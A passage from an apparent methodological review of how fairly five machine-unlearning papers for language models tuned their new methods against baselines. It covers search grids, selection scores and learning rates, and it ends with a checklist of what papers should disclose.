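Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that suppressing an answer tends to make its paraphrases more likely. They propose two remedies. BS-T also suppresses other tokens that the model considers likely, and BS-S adds answers sampled from the model to the forget set. Their appendix is unusually complete and gives these grids:

| Method | Configurations |
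|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 7 |
| NPO | 12 |
| WGA | 18 |
| SimNPO | 20 |
| RMU | 21 |
| BS-T | 25 |
| BS-S | 25 |

(WGA is a version of gradient ascent that gives less weight to tokens the model has already forgotten.)

They selected configurations by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which is also the main score in their TOFU results, and they don't mention separate validation data. The size of the search probably explains little of their lead. If all configurations were equally good and their scores had independent noise of 0.03, the best of 25 would score 0.01 higher on average than the best of 12. BS-S leads NPO by that much on the largest forget set with the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, but it comes first in all nine combinations of model and forget set, in some by 0.05 or 0.06.

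The search for BS-S was also wider than the published grid shows. The grid lists one to five sampled answers per question, while the analysis of settings includes a result with ten. Ten gave the best result, 0.65, but Li and colleagues chose four because more than five would not fit on one GPU. BS-S builds on the loss from BS-T, so it probably also benefited from that method's 25 configurations. The values they chose for both methods on the 8-billion-parameter model lie inside the search ranges.

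The learning rate is a bigger concern. Li and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method on TOFU, and gradient difference forgot less than the retrained model on all three forget sets. Dorna and colleagues searched learning rates up to 0.00005, and in their ranking the same method over-unlearned. The two papers' forgetting scores are on different scales and can't be compared, but the method probably had very different settings if it forgot more than the retrained model in one paper and less in the other.

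Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, train a model to imitate a version of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the text, with a temperature τ controlling how evenly. To choose τ, they doubled it until the output became gibberish, narrowed the range by binary search, and then looked for the best value for each task. They don't state how many values they tried or what score they used to choose the final ones. The weight on the forgetting loss varies from 0.001 to 0.4 across tasks, so they presumably tuned that too, but the appendix gives only the chosen values.

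On TOFU, the baselines ran for five epochs at one learning rate, with settings taken from earlier papers. When the task was to forget 5 per cent of the fictional authors, four of the baselines ended with a utility of exactly zero. Scoring those runs after each epoch might have found usable models. For a separate test on real-world knowledge, the baselines were tuned over two run lengths and three learning rates.

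Despite the unequal tuning, one of their results is fairly convincing. They published scores for six temperatures on the 5 per cent task, and the average of forgetting and utility ranged from 73.1 to 76.5. Their method beat the best baseline, which scored 72.6, at every temperature, and the temperature they chose for the main results, 2.3, was not the highest-scoring one. A better-tuned baseline could still overtake it. The obvious one to try is entropy maximisation, which trains the model towards uniform predictions on the forget set. It was the best baseline on the 5 per cent task but fell to 59.7 on the 10 per cent task at the same loss weight.

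*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) adds two stages to each of eleven existing unlearning methods. The first stage widens the difference between the original and unlearned models' probabilities for forget-set answers, to give a provider evidence of the deletion. The second stage drafts answers with the original model and rejects those that show too large a difference. In the main experiments, the first stage uses a margin of 6 and two loss weights of 1, so it looks lightly tuned.

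But most methods in this comparison ran at shared settings, and gradient ascent and CEU lost their utility, as described in the section on equal search. On the smallest forget set, the new stages raise CEU's retain score from 0.25 to 0.97, partly because the final answers come from the original model, which knows the retain set. Some of the gain may therefore make up for damage that ordinary tuning could have prevented. Tiwary and colleagues also apply the first stage only to methods that score below 0.95 on how well the difference separates forget-set from retain-set data. That score is one of the four they report, and the first stage trains on the same difference, so the large improvements in the score are unsurprising.

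*MLUBench* shows that a grid search for every baseline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. GPT-4o scores how well a model refuses each forget-set question from 0 to 2 points, and a made-up answer gets 0. The four baselines (gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL-regularised ascent and NPO) make the true answer less likely but never train the model to refuse. The proposed method, LUMoE, does train refusals, using a small set of added weights for each unlearning task. A commercial model identifies the subject of each question and activates the matching weights. Questions about other subjects go to the unmodified model, so utility is largely preserved as long as the identification works. The baselines would probably lose on this metric with any search budget, because tuning the learning rate wouldn't make a method like gradient ascent produce refusals.

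The table lists a follow-up experiment for each of the five papers.

| Paper | Tuning of the new method | Tuning of the baselines | Run that would test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting the Past*, TOFU, 8B | 15 or 18 scalings from one training configuration | 2 to 4 training configurations, every epoch scored | The smaller model's grids on the 8B model |
| Li and colleagues, TOFU | 25 configurations each for BS-T and BS-S, and at least one outside the grid | 7 to 21 configurations at one learning rate | Gradient difference and NPO at rates up to 0.00005 |
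| Zare Zade and colleagues, TOFU | Search over temperature, number of values not stated | Settings from earlier papers | Entropy maximisation with its weight retuned for the 10 per cent task |
| Tiwary and colleagues | Margin of 6 and loss weights of 1 | Mostly shared settings | A learning rate tuned for each method before adding the new stages |
| *MLUBench* | Refusal training with a separate model to route questions | Grid search, best configuration reported | The same refusal training without routing |

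These papers are not a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is. There seems to be no systematic survey of tuning in unlearning papers. The closest work is by Chew and colleagues, who classified eight benchmarks for models with image input and found that only two tuned each method.

A paper's conclusion may still be true even if it tried more candidates for some methods than for others. MSA did well on the smaller Llama model with fewer candidates than any weight-training baseline, and attention smoothing led at every temperature tested. A few extra runs would often be enough to tell whether an unequal search decided the result.

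### What a paper should disclose

A reader can run this check from the paper alone if it includes:

- every value tried for each method, including trials of the new method outside the final grid
- the number of training runs per method and of checkpoints scored in each run
- the chosen values, with a note of any at the end of their range
- the exact selection score, the questions behind it, and whether the reported scores include those questions
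- the seeds used in the search and those used for the reported results
- any model or data that only some of the methods could use, such as an earlier copy of the model
- a file with the scores of all candidates, so that readers can apply a different selection rule
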